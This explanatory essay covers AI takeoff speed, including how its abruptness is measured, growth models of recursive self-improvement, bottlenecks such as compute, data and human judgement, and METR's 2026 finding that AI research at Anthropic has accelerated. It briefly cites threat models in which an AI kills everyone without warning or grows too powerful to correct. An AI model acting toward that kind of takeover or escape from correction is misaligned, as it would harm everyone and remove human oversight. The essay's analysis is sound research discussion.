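# Sudden or Gradual AI Takeoff: Would the Result Be Good, Catastrophic or Unpredictable?

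## What an AI takeoff is and how its abruptness is measured

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built such a system, and writers have considered takeoffs lasting from minutes to centuries.

The length of a takeoff matters because people would need that time to check each new system's alignment (the degree to which it pursues what its developers and users intend), fix any problems they found, write laws and settle who controls the systems. A sudden takeoff happens too fast for people and institutions to do this work, in anywhere from days to about a year. Older writers call it "fast", "hard" or "FOOM". A gradual takeoff, which they call "slow" or "soft", spreads over years or decades and has large visible effects before the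 most capable systems exist. Because suddenness is measured against human response time, a change that feels slow to a programmer can still be sudden for a parliament. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the coming decisions would have to be made far faster than human institutions normally work.

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, distinguishes takeoff speed from "timelines", the field's term for when advanced AI will arrive. Takeoff speed concerns what happens after that. Someone who expects human-level AI in three years may expect either a sudden or a gradual takeoff, as may someone who expects it in thirty.

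### Good's argument

The idea of a takeoff comes from a short argument by the statistician Irving John Good (1965) in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

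This process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. "Intelligence explosion" now means a sharp speed-up of AI progress, driven by this loop, that fits years of progress into months or less. The loop does not guarantee an explosion. Good thought one would follow "unquestionably", but his premises establish only that the machine could design a better machine, not how much better or how soon. A machine that needed ten years to design a successor five percent better than itself would satisfy his premises without causing an explosion.

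Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and he expected it to transform society in an "unimaginable" way, according to a passage in the quotation archive organism.earth. No one built it by then, but his guess about its design has held up much better. He thought the first such machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

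The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, wrote down the quantity that Good had left open. A reading-group summary of the book, *Superintelligence 6*, gives the formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

The top of the fraction, optimization power, is the effort that goes into improving the system. The bottom, recalcitrance, is how hard the system is to improve with a given effort. Once the AI does the improving, each gain in its ability increases optimization power. If the easy improvements come first, each gain also increases recalcitrance. Progress accelerates if optimization power grows faster than recalcitrance. If it grows more slowly, the AI keeps improving itself, but progress slows. Good's argument gives a reason to expect optimization power to grow, but the speed of a takeoff also depends on recalcitrance.

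### What "fast or slow" runs together

People who argue over whether takeoff will be fast or slow are often arguing about different things. They may mean how long the change takes, whether it departs from the earlier trend, or whether one project or many go through it together. CeSIA treats these as separate properties, which it calls speed, continuity and polarity, and adds a fourth, how similar the competing systems are.

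A takeoff's duration and its continuity are separate properties. Suppose a capability has doubled every month for two years and continues to do so. Its growth is continuous and predictable, yet it increases about four-thousandfold in a year. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is dangerously steep. A single unexpected leap followed by ten years of little change would instead be discontinuous and slow. CeSIA suggests treating continuity as a measure of surprise. That seems right, and it explains why continuity matters for safety work even when progress is fast. If progress follows a smooth curve, developers can test a safety method on today's system with some confidence that the results will apply to tomorrow's.

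The number of projects involved in a takeoff is separate from its duration, but depends partly on it. If the leading laboratory is six months ahead of its nearest rival, the two stay roughly comparable throughout a ten-year takeoff, but the leader finishes a three-month takeoff before the rival begins. This is why CeSIA expects fast takeoffs to favour a single dominant system or organisation, and slow ones to leave several. This is only a tendency, since three evenly matched laboratories could all go through a three-month takeoff together.

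### Measuring by the clock

Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The categories reflect how much people could do in response. Within hours, nobody could pass a law or even convene the right officials. Most current disputes are about takeoffs in his moderate category, which includes both a three-month takeoff and a five-year one. Sudden takeoffs, meaning those that last days to about a year, include part of his fast category and the shorter end of his moderate one.

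Measuring how long a takeoff lasts also requires defining when it starts and ends. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for evidence about AI, found that Bostrom's bands matched common usage but that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred were generally ambiguous. "Human-level" is a poor starting point because AI systems outdo people at some tasks long before they match them at others.

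Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed more precise start and end points in a 2023 report that Astral Codex Ten describes. He measures the time from when AI can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to when it can do all of them. He forecast that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. An AI "can do" a job in this sense if it is intelligent enough in principle, even if it lacks the equipment, such as a robot body for fixing pipes. The measure therefore leaves out diffusion, the spread of a capability from the laboratory into firms, governments and daily life.

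Even when the milestones are clearly defined, the measured length of a takeoff depends on which one marks its start. AI may well become able to do a fifth of AI research before it can do a fifth of all jobs. Measuring from the earlier milestone would then give a longer takeoff for the same events.

### Measuring by world output

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to look at the economy instead. His test in effect checks whether the world goes through a period of very fast growth before growth becomes even faster. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. An economy that grows 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in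 one year requires 100 percent.

Kokotajlo applied the test to historical estimates of gross world product, looking for any period in which output doubled without ever having doubled before in four times as many years. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It most likely also met the criterion between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though records for that period are sparse. The Industrial Revolution did not meet the criterion, so it was slow by Christiano's standard. A fast AI takeoff would be the first such acceleration in five thousand years.

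"Slow" on this test can still be startling. A comment under the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works through the case in which AI labour is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that the two outputs simply add up. Let AI output triple every year and, to keep the sums easy, hold human output at 100:

| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
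| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling comes in year 5. Over the four years before it, output grows from 101 to 200, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling, so this takeoff counts as slow. Yet AI goes from one percent of human output to three times human output in five years, and for the first two of those years an economist could attribute most of the change to a good business cycle. Tripling each year is roughly the boundary in this simple model. If AI output grew appreciably faster, the one-year doubling would come before a four-year doubling was complete, and the takeoff would count as fast.

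The test is weak because output reflects only what has already spread through the economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the sudden view, raised this objection in an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He mainly expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone, with no boom first. If he is right, the takeoff would be as fast as any could be, but output would look ordinary until it was over, so the test would classify it correctly afterwards without having given any warning.

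### Measuring in years of earlier progress

A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend, measured by how many more years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. In an example from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a measure that had been rising by two units a year stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new development takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large.

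The result of such a calculation depends heavily on what one measures and how one draws the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about seven thousand years in the energy an explosive releases per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were an advance in energy per dollar. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if one fits a curve with a rising growth rate. Anyone who reports a discontinuity in AI has to make both choices, and readers should want to know how they were made.

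A common measure for AI is a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score. Early models fail nearly all of a benchmark and later ones pass nearly all of it, so a single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a short time. Combining many benchmarks of different difficulty puts old and new models on one scale even when few of them took the same tests. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, and the AI company Anthropic has its own version (AECI). The points have no natural unit, so a rise from 140 to 150 does not mean a model is seven percent more capable. A gain can be interpreted mainly by comparing how long it took with how long earlier gains took.

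Suppose the top score on an index has been rising 15 points a year. The best model scores 150, and a week later a rival releases one that scores 180. The 30-point jump equals two years of progress at the earlier rate, so it is a two-year discontinuity. If a year had passed since the last record, 15 of those points would have been expected from the trend, and the discontinuity would be one year. AI Impacts would not class even the two-year discontinuity as moderate. But its thresholds suit technologies such as bridges and ships, and a laboratory that moved two years ahead of its rivals overnight would be unlikely to consider the event minor.

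Christiano's test shows no change, because world output is the same that week as the week before. Output will stay about the same until firms have bought the model, reorganised work around it and produced more. That may take years, and the next model may arrive before then. Davidson's measure might change a lot if the extra 30 points let AI do many more jobs, or hardly at all if they don't.

The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the index rises 15 points in one year, 20 in the next, then 27, then 36, with each model improving on its predecessor by slightly more than the last one did. No single release makes a jump, but if the acceleration went on long enough, the takeoff would be very short. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that recursive self-improvement would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each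 step is only slightly faster than the one before, but that it could look much like one from a human point of view. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work.)

### When a takeoff starts and how fast it runs

The old terms can also mislead because a "slow" takeoff can change the world sooner than a "fast" one. In the text Yudkowsky was replying to, Christiano wrote that the main disagreement is about what happens before superintelligence exists. In a gradual takeoff, weaker systems are already speeding up research and changing the economy years earlier. In a sudden one, they do comparatively little until some threshold, and then the changes come all at once. If both takeoffs reach superintelligence on the same day, the slow one is further along at every earlier point, as Astral Codex Ten also observes.

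Yudkowsky objected to drawing them that way. He argued that the date when superintelligence comes within reach is not fixed and depends on how intelligence scales, which is the point in dispute. In his version, the slow curve starts a little before the fast one peaks, climbs gently and reaches the top later.

A hypothetical example shows how both men can be right. Suppose superintelligence arrives in year 10 in two possible worlds. In the gradual world, AI can do a fifth of all jobs by year 5 and half by year 8. In the sudden world, it can do very few until the last weeks of year 9. The gradual world is more changed at every point before year 10, as Christiano describes. But if the sudden takeoff happens in year 6 and the gradual one runs until year 15, the gradual world is ahead until year 6 and behind from then on. So "slow means sooner" holds if both takeoffs end at the same time, but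 can fail if they don't. A takeoff's starting date and its duration therefore have to be argued separately.

Large early effects of AI are therefore weaker evidence for a gradual takeoff than they look. They count against the most extreme version of a sudden takeoff, in which little happens before the threshold, but a takeoff could still begin gradually and end suddenly. Davidson's forecast is closer to this pattern, with three years to reach human level and at most one year for the stage beyond it. People have long disagreed about which pattern to expect. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson to Christiano's later defence of the gradual side.

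These measures do not show whether the outcome would be good. One view is that a sudden takeoff would go very well because, as Forethought argues, AI that could do the work of human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade, including cures and cheap energy. Another is that it would be catastrophic because people might get only one chance to align a system that soon became too powerful to correct. A third, which the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularized as the "singularity", is that minds far beyond the human level would change the world in ways that nobody can usefully call good or bad in advance.

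## How AI that does AI research could speed itself up

Bostrom's formula divides effort by difficulty but does not specify how fast either grows once AI does the improving. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. Researchers have since tried to estimate those returns with a model that economists built for ordinary research and development. They disagree, partly because they measure different things and partly because only a few AI companies have the most useful data.

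### Once round the loop

Much of AI research is software engineering. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a 2026 essay, describes staff looking for optimizations in complicated systems, designing and running training experiments, and building the software through which people use a model. AI systems already write a good deal of this code, so AI already does part of the work of improving AI.

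Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe one cycle of this feedback loop. Researchers, human or AI, find better ways to train models. Their discoveries raise algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power ("compute") it takes to reach a given level of ability. By one simple measure, the training time it takes to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. A company then uses the better algorithms and its training compute to produce a more capable model, which it puts to work on research. The new model does better work than the old one, or the company can run more copies of it on the same chips. Either way, the company has more research labour for the next search for better algorithms.

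### When the doublings speed up

The standard model puts Bostrom's effort and difficulty into one line. Let A be the level of software and R the research effort that goes into improving it:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant k only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, if the team stays the same size, the software's growth rate halves each time the software doubles.

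Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so R is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). As the software improves, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, r. *The AI explosion might never happen*, a LessWrong post, describes r as the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

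Take λ = 1 and a first doubling that lasts six months.

| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd | 4.2 | 6 | 12 |
| 3rd | 3.0 | 6 | 24 |
| 4th | 2.1 | 6 | 48 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 6 | 96 |
| All five | 17 months | 30 months | 15.5 years |

At r = 2, each doubling of the software takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before. But the software doing the research has also doubled, so each doubling takes only 1.41/2, or about 0.71, times as long as the last. The endless series of doublings adds up to a little over 20 months. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before, with only twice the labour to do it, so it takes twice as long. Progress continues, but it slows unless the company adds chips.

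Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so an intelligence explosion does not require research to become easier.

The returns parameter r determines the direction of the change but not its speed. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is still 2, but each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the previous one, and the doubling times add up to about 38 months. Two people who agree about r can therefore disagree by a factor of two about how long the explosion lasts.

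### Why the length of a cycle matters

Taken literally, the r = 2 column reaches infinite progress after 20 months, a point mathematicians call a vertical asymptote or a singularity. Hardly anyone in the field expects this to happen. Defenders of the model usually argue that the curve may fit well for many doublings before some limit stops it. At r = 2, ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would take less than 20 months.

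Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, thinks the model goes wrong earlier than that. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that in the equation every small gain takes effect the instant it appears. In a laboratory, a gain has to go into a new system before it can help build the next one. He calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that if it is fixed there can be no vertical asymptote, no matter how large the improvements become.

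Suppose, for example, that the level starts at 1 and each six-month cycle adds the square of the current level. The level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then, after two and a half years, more than three million. This is far faster than exponential growth, in which every cycle would multiply the level by the same number. Yet the level is finite on every date, because only a finite number of cycles have finished and each added a finite amount. The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity after six months, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

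To reach an asymptote, infinitely many cycles would have to fit into a finite time, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero, and quickly. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers designing the computers they ran on. Each doubling of computer speed would also double the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one, then half a year, and the series would end after four years. But if the cycles lasted a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length would grow without limit and no asymptote would come. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for 1 + λ − β, the power of A in his equation. It exceeds 1 in exactly the cases where λ/β does.)

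Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and designing a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and the gains from rewriting it would probably run out soon. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI took over the research from people, settle into a very fast exponential at machine speed, and then flatten as it neared some ceiling.

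Ord's result weakens the case for a sudden takeoff less than it might seem to, because a takeoff can be sudden without reaching infinity. As Ord notes, if AI merely made research ten times as fast, with no change in the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would arrive each year. His result matters more for how people should read the evidence. He shows that if some measure of AI grew 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would never produce an asymptote, though an economist using the standard equation might conclude that one was coming. No finite stretch of data can settle whether an asymptote is coming, because that depends on how the process behaves all the way up. Ord suggests that governments could require laboratories to report their generation times.

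### When people still do part of the work

The simple growth model assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption. They look for the point at which AI systems could keep progress accelerating with no growth in human staff or compute, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration, and they find it by following a small improvement round the loop. Their tool is the elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one of its inputs rises by 1 percent. The condition is:

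r × (elasticity of research effort to AI capability) × (elasticity of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Here r is the same ratio as before. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes a model 2 percent more capable on some scale, and that this extra capability adds 0.4 percent to research effort. The two elasticities, 2 and 0.2, multiply to 0.4, so r would have to exceed 2.5 for the acceleration to sustain itself. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, a 1 percent gain in software adds 1 percent to research effort. The elasticities then multiply to 1, and r only has to exceed 1.

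The condition could hold for a while and then fail. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a thousand. Total compute falls by only about half, and further improvements to that process save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, as in making a trained model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

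The loop also requires only abilities that help with AI research. AI could become superb at optimizing code against a clear score while improving slowly at work whose quality is hard to judge. That would speed up gains in algorithmic efficiency but not growth in most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration like this more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they allow that a narrow system might become broad by discovering, for example, how to learn from far fewer examples.

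### A reproduction number for improvements

Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences starts from a model with the delay already in it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the logic of epidemics, in which an infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. His number for AI is:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. With a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, R is 0.75, and the effect of each improvement fades over successive cycles. If the laboratory gets better at passing AI-made improvements into its next model and χ rises to 0.8, R becomes 1.2 and the effects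 compound, even if the AI has not become any cleverer.

In Burtsev's basic model, the formula for R does not include total research effort, so a company that doubles its staff and chips makes faster progress without moving R across 1. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether R exceeds 1, especially since amplification is very gradual just above that threshold. The delay also limits the speed of progress, as it does for Ord. With R = 2 and a delay of six months, extra progress can at most double every six months, regardless of total effort.

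Burtsev runs the model with different values of a, on a scale where today's AI is at 0, AGI at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the limit of the present approach at 1.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (none) | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the positions on the scale for illustration, set the speed of the first row so that AGI would come in 2050, and had no measurements from which to estimate a. These figures are therefore not forecasts, and the pattern across the rows is more informative than the dates. From the top row to the bottom, the wait for AGI becomes five times shorter and the takeoff after it 160 times shorter. If something like this holds, people who disagree modestly about when AGI will arrive may be assuming very different strengths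 of feedback, and so very different takeoffs.

In every run with strong feedback, R eventually falls back below 1, because Burtsev assumes a fixed limit that gets harder to approach. A new kind of AI could raise the limit and start another burst. He also shows that several laboratories can be above the threshold together even if each is below it alone, provided that improvements pass easily between them. In his illustrative runs, three openly connected groups take 2.8 years to go from AGI to superintelligence, while three secretive laboratories take 6.1, even though the open groups put in less effort.

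### Compute for experiments

The models described so far treat research effort as a single quantity. In practice, it combines people, AI systems and compute, and a shortage of one can leave the others underused.

Experiments use most of a laboratory's research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's went to experiments in 2024 and only 10 percent to final training runs. Even AI researchers that work around the clock have to wait for chips to become available. If labour can substitute for compute, a laboratory with a million AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips can keep speeding up by choosing its experiments more carefully and running smaller ones. If the two are complements, so that neither is much use without the other, adding researchers soon stops helping because there are too few chips to run their experiments.

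Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether labour can replace compute by looking at how AI companies' use of researchers and compute varied with the relative prices of the two. They fitted two versions of the model, which gave opposite answers. Labour can replace compute in the version that counts compute without adjustment, but not in the version that adjusts for the growing size of the leading models. The second version assumes that a useful experiment has to be of a similar scale to those models. Whitfill and Wu also worked on the Cunningham paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

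The disagreement comes down to whether an experiment on a small, cheap model can show what will work on a large one. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that it often can't. Algorithmic progress in training has been faster at the largest scales than at small ones, about 2.5-fold a year against 1.5-fold. If this is a fact about algorithms, AI could discover excellent methods and still have to wait for enough training compute to use them. But it may instead reflect what people went looking for. Laboratories that expected ever more compute had little reason to search for algorithms that do well without it, and AI researchers short of chips would have every reason to. I find no data in the literature that would separate the two explanations, and

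 the historical record may never do so, because compute grew throughout the period.

Even with enough chips, a laboratory has to coordinate its AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that methods for splitting a project among many workers have usually improved fast enough that a lack of researchers limited progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them. If automation multiplies the researchers very quickly, those methods may fall behind. This would appear as a low λ in the growth model.

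### Data and judgement

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, review attempts to build self-improving AI and find that most of these systems soon stop improving. Models that criticize and revise their own answers level off after a few rounds, and without an outside check they sometimes get worse. Training each model on text from earlier models can also cause "model collapse", in which the output loses variety from one generation to the next.

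A shortage of training data is a much milder problem where a computer can check the answer. An AI can write many mathematics problems, keep those whose solutions prove correct, and train on them. Much of AI research involves code, which is also fairly easy to check, so AI may begin to speed up its own research where data is least scarce.

Researchers disagree about what happens after that. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Davidson, who now works at Forethought, expects AI to discover how to learn from far less data, since people already can. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about 20 hours. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, replies that efficient learning does not help when the data does not exist, and that much of the skill of running experiments or a huge computing cluster is in people's heads. He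 expects that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, the first months of recordings would not work well enough. He expects such delays to lengthen a takeoff by several years. Reed's argument seems stronger for chip manufacturing than for software, where the AI can run the experiment itself and see the results.

Human judgement is a similar limit. Suppose AI did 90 percent of research work instantly and people still did the other 10 percent at their old pace. Research would go ten times as fast, and making the AI better at its 90 percent could not speed it up further. The tasks that will still need people are hard to predict. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of undigitized scientific papers. It also notes that designing new algorithms seemed likely to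 remain a human job until AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, began doing it.

Many researchers count "taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, as part of the work that falls to humans. The evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which its model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64 percent of the time in April 2026, against 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, draws the opposite lesson from OpenAI's internal records in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86 percent of the time. These findings can both be true, because choosing well between two options is easier than carrying a project through for weeks. The podcaster Dwarkesh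 Patel thinks that taste may matter less than people suppose, because AI research, like the mathematics AI has become so good at, greatly rewards persistence in picking up easy gains. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later Noahpinion essay, sets out his argument alongside the sceptics'.

Persistence helps only while easy gains remain. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort, and some parts of AI have clear limits. For example, if a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

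### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into their condition. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while staff and experimental compute have also tripled, which gives r = 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and on their figures an acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15 percent.

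The paper's best evidence points to a figure below that. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's staff went from no clear benefit to a self-reported fourfold gain in productivity, which is 9 percent per point, compounded. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is probably too high, but the gain per point is rising.

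Naam concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, a much larger gap than the one between 9 and 15 percent. He stresses how little AI does unaided in real research, and how quickly returns diminish. The two estimates are easier to reconcile than they look. A fourfold gain for researchers produces a smaller gain in research, because research also needs compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and under their assumptions an input's share of cost shows how much it contributes. The table applies their condition with different inputs, again over 16 ECI points. The loop sustains itself if its strength exceeds 1.

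| Yearly gain in algorithms | Gain in researchers' productivity | Share of research it applies to | Strength of loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 4-fold | all | 0.56 |
| 3-fold | 4-fold | a third | 0.19 |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | a third | 0.09 |
| 10-fold | 4-fold | all | 1.18 |
| 10-fold | 4-fold | a third | 0.39 |

With a tripling of algorithmic efficiency and a one-third share, the loop is between 5 and 11 times too weak, which is close to Naam's range, although he may have reached it by another route. The twofold gain in the third row is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The tenfold yearly gain comes from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, and it would put r near 2. With that figure and the most generous reading of the productivity gain, the loop is already strong enough. I would not

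 lean on that row, because research effort may have grown faster as well. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that went to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If algorithms improved tenfold only because effort rose that steeply, r is lower than 2.

According to the Noahpinion essay, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last, and their model of self-improvement suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They conclude that this makes an intelligence explosion less likely. Their conclusion depends on how steeply the cost rises, because a rising cost alone does not put r below 1. In the r = 2 example, each doubling cost 1.41 times as much as the one before, and progress still accelerated.

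Daniel Eth and Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that once AI automates AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns and make progress accelerate. They base this on past rates of software progress. They consider a laboratory in which AI handles the whole development cycle, whereas Naam, like Cunningham and colleagues, estimates today's feedback loop, in which people still do much of the work. So the loop could still become strong later even if it is weak now. But full automation would not guarantee an explosion. If r is about 1, as in the Cunningham calibration, a fully automated laboratory would be close to the boundary between speeding up and fading, and a modest error in the estimate could put it on either side.

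Naam also argues that AI progress shows no sign of accelerating yet, although METR has since reported an acceleration at Anthropic that it attributes mostly to AI.

All of these estimates cover only software improvements on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds that AI could design better chips and eventually help to manufacture them, so an intelligence explosion could still happen if the software loop proved too weak. Each round of hardware improvement would take much longer, because new chip designs must be manufactured and new factories take years to build. An explosion that depended on hardware would start more slowly than one in software alone, and people outside the laboratories would have more chance to see it coming.

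## What measurements and forecasts show about acceleration

The growth models do not show how much AI already speeds up AI research. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on what AI companies chose to publish. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI's help with research has begun to speed up progress, although the public cannot check most of it.

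### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on work done from 12 August to 29 October by a team equal to about two and a half full-time people. The team studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, code output and Anthropic's own estimates of algorithmic progress, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR considers a marked acceleration surprising on its face, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute. For the pace to double, some other input would have to grow a great deal.

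METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they have since risen 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly two years of earlier progress in one year.

The 95 percent interval around that figure covers only the scatter in the scores under one method of analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out how much the figure also depends on the method and on whose models are included.

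| Estimate | Speed-up over the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations from METR for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 could be the misleading figure. The ratio depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. A gain of 27 points a year is 1.9 times an old rate of 14, but only 1.4 times an old rate of 19.

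Much of the steeper slope also comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Without them, the case for a lasting acceleration is weaker. In Anthropic's earlier fit, Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, a jump of about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, was back on the trend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading. They do make it much harder to defend, but three models from one company over four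 months are still little data.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, but its growth would have had to speed up to explain a faster rise in scores. The remaining explanations are better algorithms and better use of data, and whatever allowed Anthropic to find these improvements sooner.

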